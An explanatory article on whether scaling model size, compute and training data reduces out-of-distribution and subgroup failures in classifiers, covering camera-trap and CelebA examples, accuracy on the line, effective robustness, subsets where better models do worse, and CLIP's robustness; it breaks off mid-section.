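# Does Scaling Data and Model Size Fix Out-of-Distribution and Subgroup Failures?

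## What are out-of-distribution and subgroup failures, and why might scale fix them?

A machine-learning classifier learns from labelled examples, and its developers usually judge it by its average accuracy on new examples from the same source. A model with a high average can still fail in two common ways. In an out-of-distribution (OOD) failure, it does badly on inputs from a different source or different conditions than its training data. In a subgroup failure, it does badly on examples that share an attribute, such as a dialect, sex, hospital or image background.

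Average performance has improved greatly as developers have built larger models and trained them on more data, but out-of-distribution and subgroup failures do not necessarily diminish as it improves. A group's accuracy can rise while the gap between it and other groups stays the same or grows. Scaling can mean adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), training data or computation, and these may not have the same effect.

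### A new camera and a rare hair colour

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on photographs from ten camera traps in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19.06% of new photographs from those ten cameras and 41.04% of photographs from nine others. The two sets of photographs came from the same region and showed broadly the same mix of species, but differed mostly in background, lighting and camera. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error rate for the new cameras was still more than twice as high.

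New photographs from the ten training cameras are in-distribution (ID) because they share the source and conditions of the training data. Photographs from the other nine cameras are OOD. A difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift.

Newer models have the same problem. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) tested CLIP, a pretrained model, meaning one trained on broad data that developers then use or adapt for many tasks. With a small add-on trained on African camera-trap images, CLIP scored 84.77% on African data and 16.17% on American data. Changing continents is a much harsher test than changing cameras because many of the species change too. Still, *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a benchmark of night-time wildlife images from Japan, describes the loss of accuracy at unseen locations as a central challenge for the field.

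Accuracy can drop on new data because that data is harder, rather than because of the shift. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) give the example of counting wheat heads in photographs of fields. The task is harder where farmers plant more densely, even for a model trained on those fields. To separate the two causes, they prefer to add some data from the new conditions to the training set and test again on the new conditions. If accuracy recovers, the shift caused the drop. On most of the datasets where they could run this check, adding the data improved accuracy substantially. They chose the ten datasets because performance dropped on them, and left out others where it hardly did, so *WILDS* can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

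The standard example of a subgroup failure comes from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained an ordinary image model to sort these photographs by whether the person had blond or dark hair. It labelled 94.8% of the test photographs correctly, but only 41.1% of those showing blond men. The counts in *ExMap* (2024) make the reason fairly clear. The training set has 66,874 photographs of men who are not blond and 1,387 of men who are, so a model that never labelled a man blond would be right on 98% of the training photographs of men. The test set has 180 blond men among 19,962 photographs, so a model could mislabel all of them and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

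Sex here is a *spurious* attribute, which *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) defines as one that correlates with the label without being causally related to it. A spurious correlation predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which tests models that handle both images and text, also counts correlations that are informative but unreliable. Grass behind a cow could be one example.

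Researchers split the data by both label and attribute to find such failures. Two hair colours and two sexes give four subgroups. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any subgroup, in this case 41.1%.

### How the two failures connect

Koh and colleagues put both failures into one framework. Suppose the data come from several domains, which could be cameras, hospitals or demographic groups, and each domain has its own distribution P₁, P₂ and so on. The training data are then a weighted mixture,

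P_train = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … ,

where the weights q add up to 1. The data a model meets in use are another mixture with different weights. A new camera is a domain whose weight was zero in training. With blond men, the domain was there all along but its weight was tiny, and a shift may raise it.

The boundary between out-of-distribution and subgroup failures is blurry. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes blond men, who make up 0.85% of the CelebA training data, as "weakly" out-of-distribution. Conversely, *Change is Hard* (2023) lists attributes that occur in use but never in training as one of four types of subgroup problem.

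High average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on a small group. Suppose a model has 95% average accuracy on 10,000 test cases, but only 60% on a group that makes up 5% of them. The model gets 200 of the group's 500 cases wrong, which is 40% of its 500 total errors. The other 300 errors are among the remaining 9,500 cases, where its accuracy is 96.8%.

If this model is used in a town where the group makes up half of all cases, its average accuracy falls from 95% to 78.4%, even though its accuracy on each kind of case is unchanged. This is an OOD failure, and it is also the same subgroup failure as before, which the original mix of cases hid.

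The practical reason to care about worst-group accuracy, even without a particular interest in that group, is that average accuracy cannot fall below it when the proportions of the groups change, as long as the cases within each group stay the same. This lower bound does not apply to a domain that was absent from training and testing.

### Gaps in points and gaps as ratios

Suppose a larger model halves the errors outside the group in the example, from 300 to 150, but still makes 200 errors inside it. Average accuracy rises to 96.5%, while accuracy within the group stays the same. The average could rise as high as 98% without any improvement in the group.

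A different replacement cuts the error rate from 40% to 24% inside the group and from about 3.2% to 1% outside it. The gap shrinks from 36.8 percentage points to 23, but the ratio of the group's error rate to everyone else's rises from 12.7 to 24.

| Model | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the group | Accuracy outside it | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.0% | 60.0% | 96.8% | 36.8 | 12.7 |
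| Only the others gain | 96.5% | 60.0% | 98.4% | 38.4 | 25.3 |
| Both gain | 97.9% | 76.0% | 99.0% | 23.0 | 24.0 |

When both error rates fall, the ratio between them grows if the lower one falls by a larger proportion. In the last row, the lower rate fell by 68% and the group's by 40%. This pattern is well known in public health. *Measuring health disparities* (Moonesinghe and Beckles, 2015) cites infant mortality in the United States between 1950 and 1988. The difference between the Black and White rates fell from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births, while the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate rose from 1.64 to 2.07.

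The right measure depends on the purpose. Someone in the group mostly cares that accuracy rose from 60% to 76%. For questions of fairness, Than (2026) argues in *No-Free-Fairness* for ratios, because a fixed gap in percentage points becomes a larger relative burden as errors get rarer. Than also concedes that a ratio can mislead when both error rates are tiny, since 0.02% against 0.002% is a tenfold difference that may matter to no one, and adds a minimum error rate below which the ratio stops counting. A ratio's result also depends on whether it compares error rates or accuracies. In the last row of the table, the group's *accuracy* rose from 62% to 77% of everyone else's, so a ratio of accuracies would show the gap closing.

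### Three kinds of scale

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, treat scale as three quantities: the number of parameters N, the size of the training set D, and the compute C, or the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For language models, D is measured in tokens, or pieces of words. Compute depends on the other two quantities and is roughly 6 × N × D, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024).

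When developers make a model "bigger", they usually increase its parameters, training data and compute together. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimates the best balance of parameters and data for a given compute budget. By one of its methods, a model with 1 billion parameters should train on 20 billion tokens, and one with 10 billion parameters on about 220 billion. The second takes about 110 times the compute of the first. If the larger model also does better on some dialect, the comparison alone cannot show whether the extra parameters or the extra text caused the improvement.

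Adding parameters, compute or data can affect out-of-distribution and subgroup failures differently. Extra parameters give a model room to represent rare cases but supply no examples of them. Extra compute can be used for more passes over the same photographs. Extra data can cover new conditions or add more examples of the old ones.

A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Its basic form is a power law, which Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (large language models), write in essence as

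E = aF^(−b).

E is the error and F is the scale, measured in parameters, data or compute. The constant a sets the starting level, and b sets how fast the error falls. Each time scale grows by a given factor, error shrinks by a fixed proportion.

For language models that proportion is small. Kaplan and colleagues measured error as loss, a penalty that is larger the less probability a model gives to the word that actually comes next. They found b to be about 0.076 for parameters, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. They also expected the curve to flatten before the loss reached zero.

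The same formula can describe a single group. Dividing the group's curve by the curve for everyone else gives what Held and colleagues call a relative scaling law:

ratio of errors = (a_group / a_others) × F^(b_others − b_group).

If both errors fall at the same rate, the exponent is zero and the ratio stays constant. The gap in percentage points still shrinks; if errors of 40% and 10% halve to 20% and 5%, the gap falls from 30 points to 15. If the group's error falls more slowly, the ratio grows even as the group improves. A shrinking gap in points is therefore weak evidence that scale helps the worse-performing group more.

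### The case for scale, and the case against

The simplest argument for scale is that larger datasets cover more cases. A model does poorly on images from a new camera because nothing like them was in its training data, and a large enough dataset will contain something similar. Scale also helps with rare groups. If blond men stay at 0.85% of the photographs but the dataset grows tenfold, the model has almost 14,000 of them to learn from instead of 1,387.

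Scale might also help models learn better features. A background that identifies the species at one camera is useless across thousands of cameras, whereas the animal's shape works nearly everywhere. Varied data should therefore push a model towards using shape, and a larger model has more capacity to represent it. The general trend also seems to support scaling, since OOD accuracy often rises with ID accuracy across models, a pattern known as accuracy on the line.

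In an early result of this kind, Kaplan and colleagues tested their language models on books, Wikipedia and other text unlike the training set. As the models grew, the loss on this text fell but stayed a roughly constant amount above the loss on familiar text, so the ratio of the two losses must have risen.

The argument against scale is that standard training lowers average error, and relying on a spurious correlation helps do that. About 94% of the blond people in CelebA are women. Ten times as many photographs from the same source would leave that share about the same, so the model would still learn the correlation. More parameters may not help either. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue that a large model can rely on the correlation for most cases and memorise the exceptions in its training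 data, which doesn't help it with new exceptions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls the problem "not easily resolved through scaling".

Average accuracy on OOD data can also hide failures on subsets of that data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that OOD test sets can contain large subsets on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse.

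The two arguments are less opposed than they look because unequal error has more than one cause, and Than distinguishes three. A model may be too simple to capture a group's patterns, which more parameters could fix. The sample may include too few members of the group, which more data could fix, although Than proves that achieving near-equal error ratios can require exponentially many examples in the worst case. Or the group's cases may be inherently ambiguous, such as photographs too dark for anyone to identify the animal, and no amount of scale removes that error.

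More data may not fix failures caused by spurious correlations, because the new examples can repeat the correlation instead of breaking it. Adding a hundred thousand photographs from the same ten cameras increases the amount of data as much as adding a hundred thousand from a thousand new cameras, but only the second is likely to do much to reduce a model's reliance on the background.

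## Does higher accuracy on familiar data bring higher accuracy on unfamiliar data?

For many image classifiers, higher accuracy on familiar data does bring higher accuracy on unfamiliar data, so regularly that the first predicts the second. This pattern, called "accuracy on the line", gives some reason to hope that ordinary progress will reduce OOD failures. But models can improve on both kinds of data for years and still do worse on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Some datasets break the pattern, and others follow it only on average.

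### Accuracy on the line

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models built for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used the original test photographs and several newer sets. Some of the same researchers had helped build one of the newer sets, ImageNetV2, by following the original test set's procedure as closely as they could. People label the two sets about equally well, but the models did worse on ImageNetV2.

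The size of the drop was highly predictable. Among the 78 models with ordinary training, ID accuracy explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00 after rounding). It explained slightly less on ObjectNet (0.95), which shows objects in a variety of scenes, and least on a set of video frames (0.83).

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the work to more than 3,000 models and several other kinds of image. They included older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding similar ones in the training data. For each shift, they trained many models on the same data, tested each on familiar and unfamiliar examples, and plotted the two accuracies against each other.

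| Training data | Unfamiliar test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images in ten categories) | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of its test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same categories from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region only | 0.984 | 162 |
| Camera traps, after pretraining on ImageNet | New camera traps | 0.881 | 66 |
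| Camera traps, no pretraining | New camera traps | 0.536 | 63 |

The satellite result also concerns subgroups, because its OOD score is accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world. But *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) found no strong correlation between ID and OOD worst-group accuracy in experiments that combined data from several sources and changed how common each label was in each source. It compared only five runs with different random seeds, though, a far narrower range of models than the 162 in the satellite test.

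The relationship becomes a straight line only after a change of scale. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line in plain percentages would sooner or later predict something impossible. Miller and colleagues convert each accuracy with the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, which gives the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so the step from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as the step from 50% to 84%. The fitted line is

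Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + offset.

Earlier theory did not require such a line. The standard results only limit the gap between the two accuracies, based on how different the two datasets are, and OOD accuracy could follow any pattern within that limit.

Miller and colleagues partly explain this with a simplified setting, in which a linear classifier separates two classes that form round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and pushes the clouds in a random direction. With so many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the one a given classifier relies on, so the push barely affects it. The rest of the shift affects every classifier in the same way, which produces a line with slope α/γ.

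This argument relies on the shift being independent of the models. If someone who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift, the relationship between the two accuracies can be far from linear. Taori and colleagues saw something similar with ImageNet-A, a test set containing only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than that network on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

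### Effective robustness

Because OOD accuracy tends to rise with ID accuracy, a high OOD score may only mean that a model is good in general. Taori and colleagues therefore measure effective robustness, the OOD accuracy beyond what the line predicts:

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f).

Here f is a model and β(x) is the OOD accuracy the line predicts for a model with ID accuracy x. Suppose the line predicts 60% OOD accuracy for a model with 75% ID accuracy, and 73% for a model with 85%. A model that scores 75% ID and 68% OOD then has 8 points of effective robustness. A second model that scores 85% ID and 73% OOD is more accurate on both, but its effective robustness is zero.

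High effective robustness is no use if it comes from doing worse on familiar data. Taori and colleagues tested models trained on images altered to fool them, a method called adversarial training. They scored these models on video, counting the worst prediction among neighbouring frames that look nearly the same. On one video set the models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But in a comparison of networks of the same design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on those worst frames by 8.5 points on average. The models had high effective robustness mainly because their accuracy on the ordinary frames had fallen so much.

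*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) takes a similar precaution with language models. It tests whether a model that does well on one OOD test set also does well on another, after removing the part of each score that ID performance explains. Without that step, the correlation would mostly show that models with better ID performance tend to score higher on both test sets.

### Which kinds of scale move a model along the line?

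A model that stays on the line gets better on unfamiliar data as it gets better on familiar data, and its drop in accuracy is always the one the line predicts. If the line in the example above has a slope of 1, its predictions are:

| ID accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Drop in points | OOD error rate ÷ ID error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60.0% | 15.0 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 80.5% | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 88.9% | 6.1 | 2.2 |
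| 99% | 97.2% | 1.8 | 2.8 |

As accuracy increases, the drop from familiar to unfamiliar data shrinks in percentage points, but it reaches zero only at 100%. The ratio of the error rate on unfamiliar data to that on familiar data rises, so a growing share of the model's remaining mistakes are on unfamiliar data. The 99% model is still much better for someone using it at a new site.

In separate tests on CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues varied model size (along with other settings), training length, and the amount of training data, from 1% to 80% of the full set. Each change moved models along the same line relating ID to OOD accuracy, with an R² of 0.99 every time. Taori and colleagues cut the ImageNet training set by factors of up to 32 and found that more images brought higher accuracy but no effective robustness on ImageNetV2. In these experiments, more parameters, compute or data from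 the same source raised OOD accuracy by about as much as the gain in ID accuracy predicted.

Training on data from a different source sometimes helped more. Taori and colleagues tested some models trained on much larger datasets, and a few of these rose slightly above the line. One network trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the line predicted a loss of 8.6. Another network trained on the same images fell 0.23 points below the line, so the number of images alone did not determine whether a model rose above it.

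The effect of pretraining also depended on the task. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet put camera-trap classifiers on a different line from those trained from scratch, while satellite classifiers stayed on the same line but moved up it. They guess that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints helps with a new camera position but not with satellite images, which are all taken from overhead. Models such as CLIP, which learned from images and captions on the web, departed further from the line.

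### Loss on one text predicts loss on another

Language models show a similar regularity in their loss. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on six datasets, some of them general web text and one entirely computer code. They then measured each model's loss on the datasets it had not trained on. A shifted power law fitted the results:

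L_new ≈ K × (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_new.

L_train is the model's loss on the kind of text it trained on, and L_new is its loss on another kind. E_train is the lowest loss that an unlimited model with unlimited data could reach on the first kind, and E_new is that unlimited model's loss on the second. K and κ are fitted constants. If both equal 1, L_new stays a fixed amount above L_train, which is roughly what Kaplan and colleagues saw with books and Wikipedia.

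Many of the fitted curves were nearly straight, but others bent where the two kinds of text had little in common. For models trained on web text with little or no code, further reductions in loss on familiar text helped less and less with code. The curves for multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense often bent the other way, with later reductions helping more. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that material relevant to these tests is rare in the training text and that only larger or longer-trained models learn it.

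E_new matters most for the question of scale because it is the loss that remains after parameters and data have grown without limit. It was often well above the loss that a model could reach by training directly on the new dataset, even when the two datasets looked alike. If the curves hold, no amount of text from the original dataset can fully replace training on the new one. However, E_new is extrapolated from models of at most 1.7 billion parameters.

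Brandfonbrener and colleagues used one model design throughout. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved states of models in training) across several designs. They changed one factor at a time to see whether the curve moved. Changing the pretraining data moved it substantially. Model size, the length of text a model can take in and the training algorithm's settings had little or no effect. Replacing the transformer, the usual design for language models, with the very different Mamba design moved the curve only slightly. Two models trained on the same data to the same loss should therefore perform similarly on other tasks, whatever their size. This matches the results for images, except that the "unfamiliar" data here are mostly ordinary benchmarks rather than matched test sets from new conditions.

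Since the training data determine the curve, loss on familiar data is a poor basis for comparing models trained on different data. In *SuperValid*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) switched a model's training data partway through training and found that the relation between its loss on familiar data and its benchmark scores changed abruptly. The loss on text they had written for the study kept a steady relation to the scores. They built that text from concepts in the benchmark questions, so the steady relation is less surprising than it would be for independent text.

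As Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, average loss can also fall smoothly with scale while performance improves on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few.

A lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) tracks one model's perplexity, which is calculated from the loss, during training. On familiar data, accuracy rose as perplexity fell (a correlation of −0.94). On unfamiliar data, the checkpoint with the best accuracy had one of the highest perplexities. The model had become more confident, and confident mistakes raise the loss sharply.

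### Datasets where the better models do worse

In their original work, Miller and colleagues reported a clear exception to accuracy on the line in Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals. The task is to tell whether an image contains tumour. Among models with about 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

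In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at this scatter. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes over the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. They trained thousands more with a method that pushes copies of a classifier to rely on different features.

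For nearly all of the ten networks, classifiers with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy tended to have lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. In the wider collection, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy, then fell as ID accuracy increased further.

The choice of models can hide cases where accuracy on unfamiliar data falls as accuracy on familiar data rises. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot, the downward trends were no longer visible and the points formed a vertical band, as in an earlier large study. They also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds, where the background misleads models about the kind of bird.

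Teney and colleagues propose that spurious correlations cause the negative correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. A model that relies on grass to recognise cows becomes more accurate where cows stand on grass and less accurate where they stand on sand. They prove for a simple linear model that adding one such spurious feature lowers the ID error and raises the OOD error, provided the feature's relation to the label changes enough between the ID and OOD data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant "nuisance" features can also make the correlation negative.

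These results suggest that developers who train many versions of a model and keep the one with the highest ID accuracy may discard the best one for a new hospital. The results are much weaker evidence about scale, because the Camelyon17 classifiers all had the same size and design, and most of the variation came from how long the last layer was trained. The differences in ID accuracy were also small, and Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common such trade-offs are. Methods that build in knowledge about the task have exceeded both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in their experiments, so the trade-off is not inherent to the dataset.

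On many benchmarks, accuracy on unfamiliar data rises with accuracy on familiar data, which is surprising if spurious correlations do so much harm. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), whose lead author is Olawale Salaudeen, argues that the spurious correlations in these benchmarks do not change in a way that would hurt a model relying on them, so the benchmarks cannot test for the problem. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen objects to the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

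### Subsets that reverse the trend

Salaudeen then looked for the missing failures inside the benchmarks themselves. Salaudeen and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect, which searches an OOD test set for examples on which the models with higher ID accuracy do worse. It works in four steps:

1. Train many different models on the same ID data, up to 4,200 per dataset, and measure the ID accuracy of each.
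2. Record whether each model labels each OOD example correctly.
3. Choose a subset size, then search for the subset of that size on which OOD accuracy has the most negative correlation with ID accuracy across models.
4. Measure the correlation on that subset again, using models that played no part in the search.

With as many as 146,722 examples, there are too many possible subsets to check each one, so the search gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights gradually. It applies a penalty when the weights don't add up to the chosen subset size.

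On camera-trap photographs from a location absent from training, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.89 across the whole test set but −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 photographs, about 16% of the set. In the chest X-ray test, models learned from four collections of X-rays to tell whether an image shows any abnormality, and Salaudeen and colleagues tested them on a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images. This result is more striking because the subset makes up more than three-quarters of the test set.

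The trend on most of the images can be the opposite of the trend on all of them. For example, if one model is 2 points less accurate than another on 77% of the images and 15 points more accurate on the remaining 23%, its overall accuracy is 1.9 points higher.

Salaudeen and colleagues found such subsets in every benchmark they studied, though their sizes varied a lot. The table gives the largest subset on which the correlation was still about −0.3 or lower.

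| Unfamiliar test data | Examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, another new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Camera-trap photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
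| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Two comparisons help rule out simpler explanations for the negative correlation. Random subsets of the same sizes kept the strong positive correlation of the full set, so smaller samples alone don't reverse it. The correlation was near zero on the examples that the most models got wrong, as one would expect if those images were mislabelled or too blurred to recognize, since stronger and weaker models would fail on them alike. A negative correlation requires examples that weaker models get right more often than stronger models do.

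### Does selecting a subset prove a real failure?

OODSelect searches for negative correlations, so finding them isn't surprising in itself. With thousands of examples to choose from, it could pick ones that the better models got wrong by chance. It also chooses the test data with knowledge of the models, which is the situation in which Miller and colleagues expect the linear trend to fail.

In the last step of the method, the reversal also appears on models the search had never used. This is the main evidence against the possibility that the search only picked up quirks of particular models. Since the new models might resemble the old ones, Salaudeen and colleagues also ran the search on some families of network and tested the result on different families. The negative correlation on the X-rays became weaker but remained. Subsets of different sizes, each from a separate search, also overlapped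 more than arbitrary selections would.

These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't identify the cause. Among the selected X-rays, 39% showed no abnormality, compared with 38% of the full set. If the more accurate models were simply calling more patients ill, the search would have selected mostly healthy patients. The selected X-rays differed from the rest in patients' sex and race, the presence of medical devices, and the frequency of one group of conditions around the lungs. These differences suggest that the selected cases have something in common, but they don't prove that the models relied on any of those attributes.

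For ordinary photographs, there is little evidence about what distinguishes the selected images. Salaudeen and colleagues had AI models describe the differences. The suggestions for the camera-trap images, such as frost, motion blur and glare, are plausible, but one suggestion for VLCS, a collection of everyday photographs, was "x-ray or radiographic". Salaudeen and colleagues concede that this approach does not give consistent results.

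A correlation also doesn't measure how large a failure is. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. That ranking doesn't show how many more of those patients were misdiagnosed, which a hospital would need to know. On the tissue slides, for instance, even the worst model did better than chance on the selected images.

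There is therefore good evidence that large reversed subsets exist, and spurious correlations are a plausible cause, at least for the X-rays. The stronger claim, that accuracy on the line comes from averaging over mixed data, holds for some benchmarks more than others. Only 6% of the sketches, for example, formed a reversed subset. Salaudeen and colleagues write in one version of their abstract that the positive correlation "can be an artifact" of averaging, which is a safer claim than the one in another version, that it "often" is.

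Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, showed no reversal when Salaudeen and colleagues used them zero-shot. Their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against taking this as a sign of robustness. The models had no specific training on the ID data, so the ID and OOD images may have been equally unfamiliar to them. Alternatively, both may have been in their training data, since many of the datasets are public.

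## Why were models trained on web-scale data more robust than earlier ones?

In 2021, models that learn from images and text together became the first to score much higher on out-of-distribution images than earlier image classifiers with the same in-distribution accuracy. Later experiments traced this gain mainly to the kind of images in the training data, and much less to their number. Much of the apparent robustness on sketches and paintings came from other sketches and paintings in the training set.

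### CLIP's smaller drops in accuracy

The best-known of these models is OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the internet. According to *CLIP*, OpenAI's post announcing the model, it is trained to predict which of 32,768 randomly sampled pieces of text came with a given image. The model converts images and texts into lists of numbers, and this method, called contrastive training, makes the lists for an image and its own text more similar and the lists for mismatched pairs less similar.

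A model trained this way, like CLIP, can sort images into categories without any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot use. A developer writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP selects the caption that best fits the image. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs in ImageNet's training set.

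*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared zero-shot CLIP with ordinary ImageNet classifiers on seven sets of images that differ from ImageNet, including sketches and video frames. A ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on these sets as on ImageNet's test photographs. The CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on the other sets by up to 75%. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, the close copy of ImageNet's test set, while CLIP loses about 6.

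Most of the advantage disappeared when CLIP learned from ImageNet's labels. Radford and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features using the ImageNet training set. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven other sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2 but dropped by 4.7 points on artworks and other renditions and by 3.8 on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings. A classifier trained on only 16 examples per category matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust.

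OpenAI compares ordinary ImageNet models to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past papers. On this view, the extra 9.2 points came from patterns that hold only in ImageNet. But Radford and colleagues wrote that they could not say confidently whether spurious correlations explained the gain. They also warned that a zero-shot model can still rely on a spurious correlation that holds both on the web and in the test images.

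CLIP's advantage was also limited to natural shifts, where the test images are unaltered but come from a different source. On the other tests in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), CLIP was generally no more robust than standard ImageNet models.

### The number of images

CLIP's training set was about 300 times the size of ImageNet's, but its size may not explain CLIP's robustness. When Taori, Miller and their colleagues trained models on random fractions of a dataset, accuracy changed but effective robustness (OOD accuracy beyond what ID accuracy predicts) did not. Fang and colleagues conclude from this that the quantity of data did not cause CLIP's robustness. The datasets in those experiments were far smaller than CLIP's, so this conclusion assumes that the same pattern holds at hundreds of millions of images.

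Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2021), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They pretrained networks on 1 million to 13 million images from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with many more categories than the usual ImageNet, and then trained each network on ImageNet itself. They varied the number of images and the length of training separately:

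- Going from 1 million images and 112,000 training steps to 13 million images and 1.12 million steps reduced error on unfamiliar test sets by 20–30%.
- Replacing a ResNet-50 with a deeper network three times as wide reduced error by 5–20%.
- The longest training gave lower accuracy than a medium length unless the network had all 13 million images, so the extra compute was only useful with enough data.

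They also created artificial images that varied the size, position and rotation of objects, and found that models became less sensitive to all three as training data and parameter counts grew.

The two sets of results measure different things. Djolonga and colleagues measured the whole fall in the error rate, including any part that a rise in ImageNet accuracy would have predicted. Effective robustness excludes that part, so more data can make a model much better on unfamiliar images while its effective robustness stays at zero.

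This may not fully resolve the disagreement. Djolonga and colleagues also report that scale helped much more on unfamiliar images than on ImageNet, where the gains were marginal. Some imbalance is normal for models that stay on the line, because a harder test set leaves more room to improve. The extra images also came from a broader collection than ImageNet, so the experiment changed more than the quantity of data. The fall in error is the more useful result for someone choosing a classifier, but it doesn't explain why CLIP did so much better than other models with the same ImageNet accuracy.

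### The kind of images

CLIP also learned from different images than earlier classifiers, trained on captions instead of category labels, had a contrastive training task, and used captions again when classifying. Model size and design were unlikely causes, since Radford and colleagues had found that neither affected the robustness of their CLIP models. Fang and colleagues tested the remaining differences one at a time.

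To test the effect of language on robustness, researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They trained CLIP models on the photographs with this text, and ordinary classifiers on the same photographs with their category labels. On most of the shifted test sets, both kinds of model showed roughly the same relationship between standard accuracy and accuracy under shift, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

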